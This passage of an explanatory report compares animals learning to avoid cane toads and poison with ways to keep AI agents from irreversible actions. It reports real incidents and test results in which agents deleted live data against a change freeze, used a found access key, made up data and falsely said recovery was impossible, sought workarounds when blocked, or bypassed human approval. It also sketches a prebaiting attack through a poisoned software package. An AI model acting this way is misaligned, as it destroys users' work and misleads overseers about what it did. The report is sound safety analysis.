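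An agent may need to ask for permission as well as information. It may know how to delete a file but not whether it is allowed to. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a picture to the trash or delete it permanently.

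The models chose an action less often when it was made irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. Irreversibility therefore had some effect on their choices, although several of the pairs also differed in other ways. In scenarios where at least two of the three human judges would not have acted without checking, the models still chose to act 20% to 59% of the time.

Those figures come from models judging actions described to them. When the models had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, all ten asked less often than when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its attempts. The two tests differed in several ways, and the instructions for the practical one did not mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, the results show that a model's answers about when it would ask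 are a poor predictor of when it will ask during a task.

Clear rules worked much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled whether to act or ask, they were 97.3% to 100% accurate, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. A developer could therefore require an agent to ask before any permanent deletion, instead of relying on it to notice that it should. Someone still has to decide which actions the rule covers, which is difficult, as the start of this report showed with attempts to classify agents' tools.

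### Young animals and their mothers

A young orangutan's mother is something like the mentor in the proofs. She shows it what she eats, and it depends on her less as it grows up. But she does not take over when it meets something strange, and it can learn from her only about the foods she eats while it is watching. An AI agent can ask its mentor about the exact case it faces, if it recognises that it needs help.

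Parents also protect their young by controlling what they can reach. Cohen and colleagues observe that human parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The child can then learn from small injuries which dangers to avoid. Developers can similarly use backups and test servers to make many of an agent's mistakes recoverable, but only for dangers they have thought of.

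## When the first mistake kills

A parent or developer can make a danger survivable only if they have foreseen it. The predators of northern Australia had nothing in their past to prepare them for cane toads. People brought the toads from Hawaii to Queensland in 1935 to control beetles in the sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles and have been spreading west across the tropics since.

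An adult cane toad carries enough heart poison to kill most native predators within minutes if they try to eat it. The steps described so far do little to protect these predators. A toad looks much like a frog, so a predator may bite it without caution. Even a brief bite can kill the predator before it learns to link toads with illness and avoid them.

### Monitor lizards with and without toads

Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020), in *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, offered two species of monitor lizard both toad legs and harmless food, such as a chicken neck or an egg, at 41 sites across Australia. Toads had lived at some sites for up to 84 years and had not yet reached others. Almost all the lizards that ate anything took the harmless food. In toad-free areas, 60% of them also ate a toad leg. In invaded areas none did, even where toads had arrived only five or six years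 earlier.

The lizards in invaded areas might have learned to avoid toads or inherited the habit, or the lizards that ate toads might have died. Pettit and colleagues compared different lizards in different places, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

Deaths alone could produce the same result. If refusing toads were a fixed trait, the 60% of lizards that ate them would die, and a later survey would find no toad-eaters even though no lizard had learned anything. But this would reduce the population by 60%, and many populations of one of the species, the yellow-spotted monitor, have fallen by more than 90%. If instead every lizard attacked 60% of the toads it met, only 6% would survive meeting three large toads. The real declines are closer to this second case, so many of the lizards that refused one toad probably attacked a later one.

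For *Predators learning to avoid toxic invasive prey*, Ward-Fear, Brown and Shine (2020) offered wild yellow-spotted monitors small toads that could make them ill but not kill them, then followed the lizards as large toads invaded. Lizards that ate the small toad died less often than those that fled from it and so learned nothing. Lizards that stayed but rejected the toad had the lowest death rate, although they had never been ill from eating one.

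Lace monitors, the second species in the survey, show how much quick learning can help. They were just as ready to eat their first toad, but they remain common in many places that toads invaded long ago. Pettit and colleagues cite earlier trials in which every inexperienced yellow-spotted monitor ate a second toad and no lace monitor did. If half the toads in an area are small enough for a lizard to survive eating, a lizard that learns from one toad has a 50% chance of surviving to learn, while one that needs two has a 25% chance.

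The breeding experiments described earlier showed that northern quolls inherit some of their avoidance of toads. In freshwater crocodiles, the evidence points more towards learning. Aiyer, Shine and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey*, hung toad and chicken baits beside pools in two regions. Where toads had not arrived, crocodiles took 262 toad baits and 290 chicken baits. Where toads had lived for about eight years, they took five toad baits and 19 chicken baits. An earlier study had found that newly hatched crocodiles were equally ready to eat toads wherever they came from. If avoidance were inherited, hatchlings from areas with toads should have been less willing to eat them.

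The crocodiles that lived with toads also rarely fed on land. They took one of their 24 baits (4%) from the bank, compared with 25% of baits in the toad-free region. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that a crocodile that seizes a toad in the water may be able to rinse off some of the poison. However, 24 baits is a small sample, and the two regions also differed in ways other than the presence of toads.

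### Teaching crocodiles with toad baits

In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) tried to keep crocodiles from being killed by their first toad. Working with Indigenous rangers in the Kimberley region of north-western Australia, they put out 2,395 baits. Each was a dead toad without its head, poison glands or internal organs, injected with lithium chloride to cause nausea. The baits hung just above the water at four sites for five nights. On the first and last nights, a chicken neck hung beside each toad.

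Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first day, 78% on the second and about half on each of the last three, ending at 51%. At one isolated site with many crocodiles, they took more than 90% of both the toad and chicken baits on the first day, but 26% of the toads and 76% of the chicken on the last, so loss of appetite does not fully explain the decline. Consumption fell more slowly where crocodiles could move in from other pools, perhaps because untrained animals kept arriving.

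The best record of deaths comes from Danggu Geikie Gorge, where rangers run boat tours three times a day for half the year. Toads arrived there in 2019, and the baiting took place late in the 2021 dry season. The table compares the gorge with Roundwater, a nearby group of pools that received no baits.

| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33% of the population) | No figure |
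| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021, whole year | 12 (about 6%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2021, after baiting | 3 (1.5%) | No figure |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

The researchers describe a 95% fall in deaths, from about 30% of the population in 2020 to 1.5% after the baiting. But the lower figure covers only the end of the 2021 season. Over the whole year, deaths fell from 30% to about 6%, and some of that fall seems to have come before the baiting could have had any effect. The crocodiles died between July and November, so if the 63 deaths in 2020 had been evenly spread, about 38 would have occurred by the end of September. In 2021, only nine crocodiles had died by the time the baiting ended.

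Roundwater, the only control site, held about 20 to 30 crocodiles, so two extra deaths make a large difference to its percentages. The researchers wanted more control sites but thought it wrong to leave other populations unprotected. They found no crocodiles killed by toads at the other baited sites after the trials, but they had no similar unbaited sites for comparison.

The rise to 11% in 2022 has at least two possible causes. Some trained crocodiles may have lost their aversion. When the researchers baited again in the second year at Bandilngan, another gorge, crocodiles took many toad baits at first and then gave them up faster than before, as if relearning the aversion. Untrained crocodiles may also have replaced those that died. The reported percentages imply that Danggu had around 200 crocodiles each year, even though about 60 had died in each of 2019 and 2020.

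Ward-Fear and colleagues could not track individual crocodiles, so they don't know whether the ones that ate baits were the ones that survived. All the toads they offered contained lithium chloride, which tastes salty, so the crocodiles might have learned to avoid salty toads rather than toads in general. They think this unlikely, because crocodiles swallow such prey quickly and often live in slightly salty water. The fall in deaths also suggests that at least some crocodiles had learned to avoid live toads.

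### Training quolls

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (2010), O'Donnell, Webb and Shine gave 31 young captive quolls a tiny dead toad containing a drug that causes nausea. They then released these quolls and 31 untrained ones, all with radio collars, into areas with toads. Five of the 17 untrained males soon died after attacking large toads, and so did two of the trained males. The researchers confirmed no toad deaths among females. They suggest that males are bolder and often bite without sniffing first, while a cautious female may get only a mild dose and learn from it.

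The researchers estimated that 88% of trained males remained alive and in the area from one day to the next, compared with 58% of untrained males. Over five days, this would leave 53% of the trained males and 7% of the untrained ones. These figures overstate deaths because they count quolls that moved away as losses. Monitoring lasted only about a week on average, though at least four quolls were still alive four months after release.

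A report by Webb, Legge and colleagues, *Can we mitigate cane toad impacts on northern quolls?*, gave reason to hope that the benefit could last. It described a long-term study in which each generation of quolls learned to avoid toads, and concluded that putting out baits once could protect a population.

A larger field trial produced the opposite result. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) compared three quoll populations that received training baits with four that did not. After toads arrived, the untrained populations fell by 65% and the trained ones by 94%. Most trained animals had lost their aversion within 120 days. The drug dose may also have been too low, and the researchers did not choose the baited sites at random, so those populations may have been at greater risk from the start. Indigo adds that earlier studies may have mistaken inherited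 avoidance for the effects of training.

An earlier thesis, *Safeguarding the northern quoll* (Indigo, 2020), modelled when baiting could save a quoll population from toads. Baiting had to train a large share of the quolls before the toads arrived, and mothers had to pass the avoidance on to their young. If mothers didn't, each new generation would meet its first toad without having learned to avoid it.

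### Lizards that passed the wrong test

Training can also work in captivity and fail in the wild. Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*, fed eight captive yellow-spotted monitors sausages of toad meat with lithium chloride, and fed eight others chicken. Before and after the meal, each lizard spent an hour with a live toad held in a mesh container. The trained lizards lost almost all interest in the toad. One had clawed at the container 419 times before training and did not touch it afterwards.

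The researchers then released the lizards and followed them for 60 days. Toads killed three of the trained lizards and four of the untrained ones, and one from each group disappeared. How strongly a lizard had avoided the toad in captivity did not predict how long it survived. The groups of eight were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from training, but there was no sign of the large benefit that the captive test had suggested.

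The same group had much better results when they offered small live toads to lizards in the wild. Nine of 16 trained lizards survived longer than 110 days, compared with one of 31 untrained ones. Ward-Fear and colleagues suggest that lizards learn what toads look like and how they move from a live toad, but learn mainly how toads smell and taste from a sausage. A lizard needs to recognise a toad before biting, because even seizing one briefly can be fatal.

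The two trials were about 120 kilometres apart and differed in other ways, so they do not prove that the sausages caused the difference in results. Toads were still scarce during the sausage trial, which may explain why untrained lizards did better there than in the live-toad trial. That would have left less room for training to help.

*We can't eradicate deadly cane toads* (Ward-Fear and Shine, 2024) describes a later project that gave whole populations the chance to learn from live toads. The team collected female toads that were about to breed and moved their eggs or tadpoles to places the invasion would soon reach. Yellow-spotted monitors remained abundant at the three sites that received these "teacher toads", while equally large populations collapsed at four nearby sites without them. This is stronger evidence than the captive experiment because the project measured whether populations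 survived a real invasion, although seven sites are a small sample.

### How pest controllers defeat a cautious rat

Conservationists try to make an animal ill before it meets a lethal dose, but pest controllers try to avoid giving rats a non-lethal dose, because rats that survive a poisoned bait often refuse it afterwards. Meehan writes in *Baiting Technologies*, a 1996 review of pest control, that brown rats may also leave a new bait alone for several days.

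Prebaiting with harmless food gets round both of the rats' defences. By the time the pest controller adds the poison, the bait is familiar, so the rats eat a full meal. The food was safe when they tested it, but they couldn't learn from those tests that someone would later poison it.

A slow poison makes this first stage unnecessary. The rat nibbles the bait, feels well and eats more, so the poisoned food acts as its own prebait. Meehan's list of features for an ideal rat poison includes a lethal dose in a normal amount of food and symptoms that start slowly.

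Early field tests showed that slow poisons did not overcome every defence. Armour and Barnett put out food laced with the slow poison dicoumarol on a refuse tip with at least 1,600 rats. Seven weeks of baiting killed about three-quarters of them, but another 14 weeks with a different food reduced the remaining population by at most 18%. The researchers suspected that some rats disliked the taste and others had slowly become shy of the bait, while breeding replaced many of the dead. The rats had multiplied quickly before the test, with the amount of wheat they ate each day rising about 41-fold in eight months.

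Other animals have different defences, and pest controllers have had to adapt to them. Moles clean earthworms before eating them, which removes any powdered poison, so pest controllers dipped the worms in a strychnine solution that soaked in. House mice show little fear of new food, but Meehan describes groups in Birmingham and London that refused all cereals, poisoned or not. Researchers thought this had a genetic basis. Nobody could control these mice with bait until someone discovered what they would eat.

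### A survivable version has to come first

In all of these cases, an animal can learn from experience only if it meets a survivable version of the danger before a lethal one. A simple calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose that a predator attacks every toad until it has learned its lesson, and that a share *s* of the toads it meets are small enough to make it ill without killing it. If it needs *k* lessons, then

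chance of learning in time = *sᵏ*

If a predator must survive eating one toad to learn to avoid them, only 5% of predators learn in time when 5% of toads are small, compared with 80% when 80% are small. If it must survive eating two, the figures fall to 0.25% and 64%.

A toad invasion exposes predators to the most dangerous toads first. Very large toads dominate the front, as Ward-Fear and colleagues explain in their comparison of sausages and live toads, and small ones become plentiful only after the invaders breed, when many predators are already dead. Teacher toads reverse this order, so predators meet small ones first. Once toads are breeding in an area, their young may keep training new generations of lizards without further help, which might be one reason lizards still refuse toads 80 years after an invasion.

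The survivable version must also resemble the lethal one closely enough for the animal to recognise the danger, and the aversion must last until the animal meets the lethal version. For example, an aversion that fades after 120 days won't protect an animal that meets its first large toad after 150.

### Training AI agents on contained failures

Developers can give an AI agent a survivable first disaster more easily than conservationists can give one to a lizard. They can let the agent wipe a copy of a server. The disaster can be full-scale because nobody depends on the copy's data. Every later copy of the trained agent can also benefit from the lesson, whereas each quoll has to find a bait or learn from its mother.

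It is less clear whether the agent will apply the lesson outside the copy, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Caution learned in a simulator carried over to Wendl and colleagues' race car, and Trinh and colleagues' training in asking questions carried over from one kind of test exercise to another. But Danesh and colleagues found that no single method of deciding when to hand over to an expert worked best across unfamiliar tasks. The models that Pochampally tested asked for permission less often when carrying out tasks than when judging them. Nobody had trained those models for either test, but the gap resembles the one between the lizards' behaviour in captivity and their survival in the wild.

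Together, these experiments suggest that lessons carry over best when the practice setting closely matches the real one, and that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in real use. None of them trained an agent on contained disasters and then counted its irreversible errors on a live system.

An agent could learn to avoid some accidental feature of its training, as the crocodiles might have learned to avoid salt. Suppose that every disaster in training happens on a server called "test-01" and every harmless deletion happens elsewhere. An agent that refuses to delete anything on "test-01" would get a perfect score in training, but would later delete the only copy of a customer's files on a server with another name. Developers can guard against this by making some deletions on "test-01" harmless and having some disasters happen on servers that look like a customer's. Offering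 the crocodiles toads without salt would have served the same purpose.

The practice must also include delayed harm. If each exercise ends an hour after the agent deletes a file, the agent will never see what happens when someone needs that file at the end of the month. The deletion will look safe, much as a slow poison does to a rat. In a simulation, developers can move the clock forward a month or compare the files with a record of what should be there. They also have to simulate how people outside the system would react. An email sent inside a sealed copy reaches nobody, so without a simulated angry customer, the agent may learn that sending it does no harm.

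An attacker could also prebait agents by publishing a harmless software package, waiting until agents install its updates routinely, and then adding code that deletes files. An agent that has used the package safely 1,000 times has good evidence about the old versions but very little about the new one. Contained practice could include packages that turn harmful after a long safe period, so the agent learns to check what changed before trusting an update.

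## Building the steps into an AI agent and testing the result

AI agents have already destroyed live data in ordinary use. Accounts of these cases from 2025 and 2026 often show which protective step was missing, but most come from news reports, users' posts or companies that sell security products.

### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. SFist (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent deleted his live database anyway, made up data and reports, and told him that recovery was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days after Lemkin announced it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire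 Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Masad's post calling the deletion "unacceptable" and adds that the company had backups.

Lemkin had asked for the right step in his instructions, but nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing the live database without his approval. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier state, including the database. Lemkin at first believed the agent's statement that nothing could be undone, but he later ran the rollback and recovered his data.

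*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an incident at the startup PocketOS in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a routine task when it found an access key in the code it was scanning. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted both the database and its backups. The missing step here was a limit on permissions. The agent had no need to reach the live database, and the backups gave no protection because the agent could delete them too.

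Other agents failed to recognize the situation they were in. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed a database, and backups recovered only part of the data. The agent's caution failed as a quoll's does with a toad, because the dangerous case looked like a familiar one.

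Several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model reported losses at about the same time. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) lists three. In one, Sol wiped nearly every file on an executive's Mac during a clean-up. In another, a developer lost a live database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not requested. In all the reported cases, Sol had full access to the computer with no sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can change. These cases are a good reason to use a sandbox, but they don't show how much it reduces the risk, because the list leaves out everyone who gave Sol full access and lost nothing.

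OpenAI had described a similar error when it released the model. According to nocode.tech's *Vibe Coding*, a user told Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others, a loss that checking with the user would have prevented.

Asking for approval does not help if the person cannot see what they are approving. The software company Docker describes two cases with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. In one, a user had left the permission prompts on, but the system did not detect that a command would expand to cover far more than it seemed to, and he lost every file he owned on the machine. In the other, the agent mistakenly created a folder named "~" and later tried to remove it. Because "~" is also shorthand for the user's home folder, the command deleted the home folder instead. A dry run that listed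 the affected files could have exposed both errors.

Agents can also act too fast for anyone to step in. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly destroyed about 466 files a second. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files.

Two security companies have tried to count such cases. Adversa AI lists nine between June 2025 and July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data, and estimates that about half happened because users had switched off safeguards. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage with no attacker involved. The two lists cover different kinds of damage, and neither gives a rate because that would require knowing how many runs went well.

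### Cleaning up a company's storage

Suppose a company asks an agent to free 2 terabytes on a shared storage server. The agent finds 1,000 folders that look disposable, such as old installers, temporary exports and the files of people who have left. It could delete them all within seconds, but following the animals' steps would take it several months.

Before it changes anything, it sorts the available actions by whether someone could undo them:

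| Action | Can someone undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| List or read folders | Nothing changes | Act alone |
| Move a folder to quarantine | Yes, until someone empties the quarantine | Act alone, within limits |
| Change the rule that deletes old files automatically | Only until the rule next runs | Ask first |
| Delete a folder permanently | No | Ask first, after a waiting period |
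| Anything else | Assume not | Ask first |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. A deletion is recoverable if a good backup exists, so the agent restores 20 folders from the backup to a separate location and compares them with the originals. This would reveal a backup that had failed completely, but if the backup had left out only 1% of the folders, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including a missing folder. The company also keeps its backups under an account that the agent cannot use.

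The agent then checks for anything unfamiliar, starting with the server itself. It looks up the server in the company's register to find out whether it is live, because a server with a name such as "test-02" may still be in live use. It compares each folder with those that staff have deleted before without complaint, by file type, owner, date of last use and whether any program still refers to the folder. Suppose 940 folders match earlier cases and 60 do not. One of the 60 contains video projects and has no listed owner.

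The agent tries a recoverable version of deletion on the 940 folders by moving them to quarantine, a storage area from which staff can restore anything. It moves ten first, 100 the next day, and then the remaining 830. Its account can put folders into quarantine but cannot empty it, and the system allows at most 100 moves an hour. A move can still do lasting harm if, for example, the payroll program needs one of the folders that night. Starting with ten makes it less likely that many programs will be affected at once.

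The agent now has to wait for delayed effects. A week is long enough to reveal a program that uses a folder every day. It takes about 35 days to cover monthly reports, 100 days to cover quarterly ones and 13 months to cover an annual audit. The company might choose 100 days for most folders and 13 months for those from the finance department. It must keep its backups for longer than the quarantine, or there could be no copy left soon after the quarantined folder is deleted.

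Throughout, the agent records each action before taking it, in a log that it cannot change. Each entry gives the folder's original location, its contents, and the rule that selected it, such as "not opened for a year". If an accountant reports a missing spreadsheet on day 40, an engineer can restore it and see which rule was at fault. The engineer can then review the other folders that the same rule selected before anyone deletes them. The agent should not respond to the complaint by keeping every spreadsheet forever, which would be an example of the hot stove effect.

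The agent asks about the 60 unfamiliar folders and asks again before the final deletion. A useful question lists all the files, when they were last used, and what will happen if the answer is yes. If nobody replies, the agent leaves the folder in place.

### What the steps save and what they cost

Suppose each permanent deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable if the agent takes no precautions. The compounding formula used earlier for risky foods gives a 63% chance of at least one loss over 1,000 deletions. If a check stops 95% of these losses, the chance falls to about 5%.

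On average, only one of the 1,000 folders is dangerous, so at least 59 of the 60 questions about unfamiliar folders are likely to be unnecessary. At three minutes each, the questions take three hours of staff time. Grouping them by owner would reduce that to one hour if 12 people own the 60 folders and each needs five minutes to go through a list.

Needless questions also make the answers worse. Suppose all the protection comes from questions, and a tired employee approves one in five dangerous deletions without reading the list. The check then stops 76% of losses instead of 95%, and the chance of at least one loss rises from 5% to 21%.

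Users may stop answering an agent's approval requests altogether if it asks too often. Adversa AI explains that a coding agent can run dozens of commands a minute, and that people switched off the approval prompts because of the frequent interruptions. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions is more likely to get careful answers.

The delay also costs money, because quarantined folders still take up space. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 2 terabytes for 100 days costs about $130. A company whose server is nearly full may need to move the folders to other storage, because leaving them there could stop its programs from working.

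Whether these steps are worthwhile depends on how much the company could lose. The check reduces the average number of losses from 1 to 0.05. If a loss costs $100,000, the check saves $95,000 on average, far more than it costs. It saves only $95 if a loss costs $100, which may not cover the staff time. The company can therefore reasonably let the agent delete temporary files without the check if a program can recreate them.

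These figures also assume that the check fails at random. If the agent and the program that checks it run on the same model, they may overlook the same dangers. If the check misses all dangers in half of the cases and stops 95% of them in the other half, it stops 47.5% overall, and the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 deletions is about 41%.

### Current tests of destructive actions

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but not a deletion that has already happened. Tests therefore need to examine what agents do as well as what they write.

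OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such test in simulated workplaces that included email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a written confirmation policy, which told them when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often Astra and the older Sol caused outcomes that the user had not approved.

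| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy made a large difference for Sol, which agrees with Pochampally's finding that models are better at following clear written rules than at judging when to ask. The policy made much less difference for Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions.

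Even where Astra took no destructive actions in the trials, it may have made irreversible errors, because some unauthorised payments and messages also cannot be undone. The true rate of destructive action may also be above zero, since a rare failure may not show up in a limited number of trials.

OpenAI also simulated ordinary work using 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model produced a new final turn while another model simulated the software tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%). At these rates, the chance of at least one serious flag in 1,000 tasks would be 47% with Astra and 74% with Sol.

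However, a flag does not necessarily mean an irreversible loss. The four Astra examples OpenAI describes concern excessive access or permissions, and none involves deleted data. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model had to choose between the real session and Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With those tasks excluded, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

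One test examined whether an agent stops and asks when it meets a barrier, such as an error saying that it lacks access. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%, although the stakes were mostly low. This failure resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent used a key it came across, but it has no parallel in animals.

Asking for permission only helps if the agent waits for an answer. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it might attack software projects outside the exercise. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Explicit limits reduced misbehaviour from 60 of 499 runs, when the instructions did not mention internet access, to two of 500, when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the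 exercise might be simulated, so its behaviour in real systems could differ.

Anthropic's models have also improved at avoiding destructive actions. In a test on a simulated system, their failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

*Claude Code*, a companion summary, describes another test in which Anthropic took coding sessions that had contained a destructive action and had models continue from the point just before it. Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40% to 48% of the reruns and Mythos Preview in 18% to 25%. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Anthropic chose sessions that had already led to harm.

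The reruns also show that a model can act safely once and destructively the next time in the same situation. If the chance of a destructive action is 40%, three rehearsals in a row will still go well 22% of the time. One safe test of a storage agent on a copy of the server is therefore only limited evidence that the agent will act safely on the real one.

An AI agent can take fewer destructive actions without refusing more requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did both substantially less often than Opus 4.7. But newer models do not improve on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models but was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass human approval.

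A model may also identify an action as wrong and still take it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examines why models' safety judgements fail to control what they do as agents. Pochampally found a similar gap with requests for permission.

None of these tests compares an agent that follows all the steps in the storage example with one that follows none. Such a test would need about 60,000 actions without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk of a loss is below 0.005% per action, the level that the 95% check is supposed to achieve. It would also have to run long enough for delayed harm to appear, whereas OpenAI's simulation covered only one turn of each task.

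### Where agents differ from animals

Copies of one model share its errors. Animals differ in how readily they try new food, so some will usually survive a new poison. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model mistakes archive folders for rubbish and deletes them, and that 10,000 companies use it. The average loss is 100 archives, the same as if each company had an independent 1% risk. But with independent risks the total would nearly always be close to 100, while with a shared flaw there is a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance that all 10,000 companies lose their archives.

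Releasing an agent in stages can reveal a flaw that all its copies share before it reaches everyone, and having a different model check the agent's work can catch some errors that those copies would miss. Copies do not always act identically, as the reruns of Claude Code sessions showed, but they differ by chance, and no copy is reliably more cautious than the others.

The harm from an agent's mistake falls on other people. A rat that eats poison suffers the consequences itself, so natural selection has made rats careful, but an agent loses nothing when it deletes a file. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the staff of the Swedish television series lost months of work. A law professor lost a year of lecture notes after asking an agent to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering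 pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

The company that runs an agent may not bear the full cost either. Suppose a clean-up saves a company $50 but has a 0.1% chance of destroying customer data worth $1 million. The average loss to customers is $1,000, but the clean-up looks profitable if the company counts only its own costs. Market pressure, unlike selection on rats, can favour taking that risk unless contracts or laws make the company pay for the damage.

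Agents also lack a built-in signal of harm, like the illness a mouse feels after drinking something toxic. When an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the computer usually reports that the command succeeded. If the agent's task is to free space, the deletion even counts as progress.

The closest thing to an internal alarm comes from studies of a model's internals. Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its destructive actions were transgressive as it carried them out. This awareness did not stop the model, so it did not work the way nausea does in rats.

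An agent's apology can't replace a signal either. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the agent that deleted the lecture notes blamed its own carelessness. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. The model writes it afterwards, usually in response to an angry user, and the text may not describe what caused the action. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. Engineers should look for the cause in the log.

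Developers therefore have to build the signal themselves. The storage agent could compare the server each day with a list of what should be there, and treat every request to restore a folder as a sign of a mistake. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and can pause or end a session if the agent makes destructive changes that nobody requested. Such a monitor has to work quickly, because at the speed TechRadar describes, a warning after one minute would come too late for about 28,000 files.

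In other ways, agents have an advantage over animals. Their developers can rehearse tasks before release, as when OpenAI could replay more than 54,000 tasks before releasing Astra, while a rat can't rehearse a meal without eating it. Agents and their developers can also learn from errors that happened anywhere in the world. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

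These records can be wrong, even about well-known cases. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says that Anthropic operated Cursor, but a separate company did. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered his database with a rollback. An agent that relied on that entry after a similar accident might not try a rollback.
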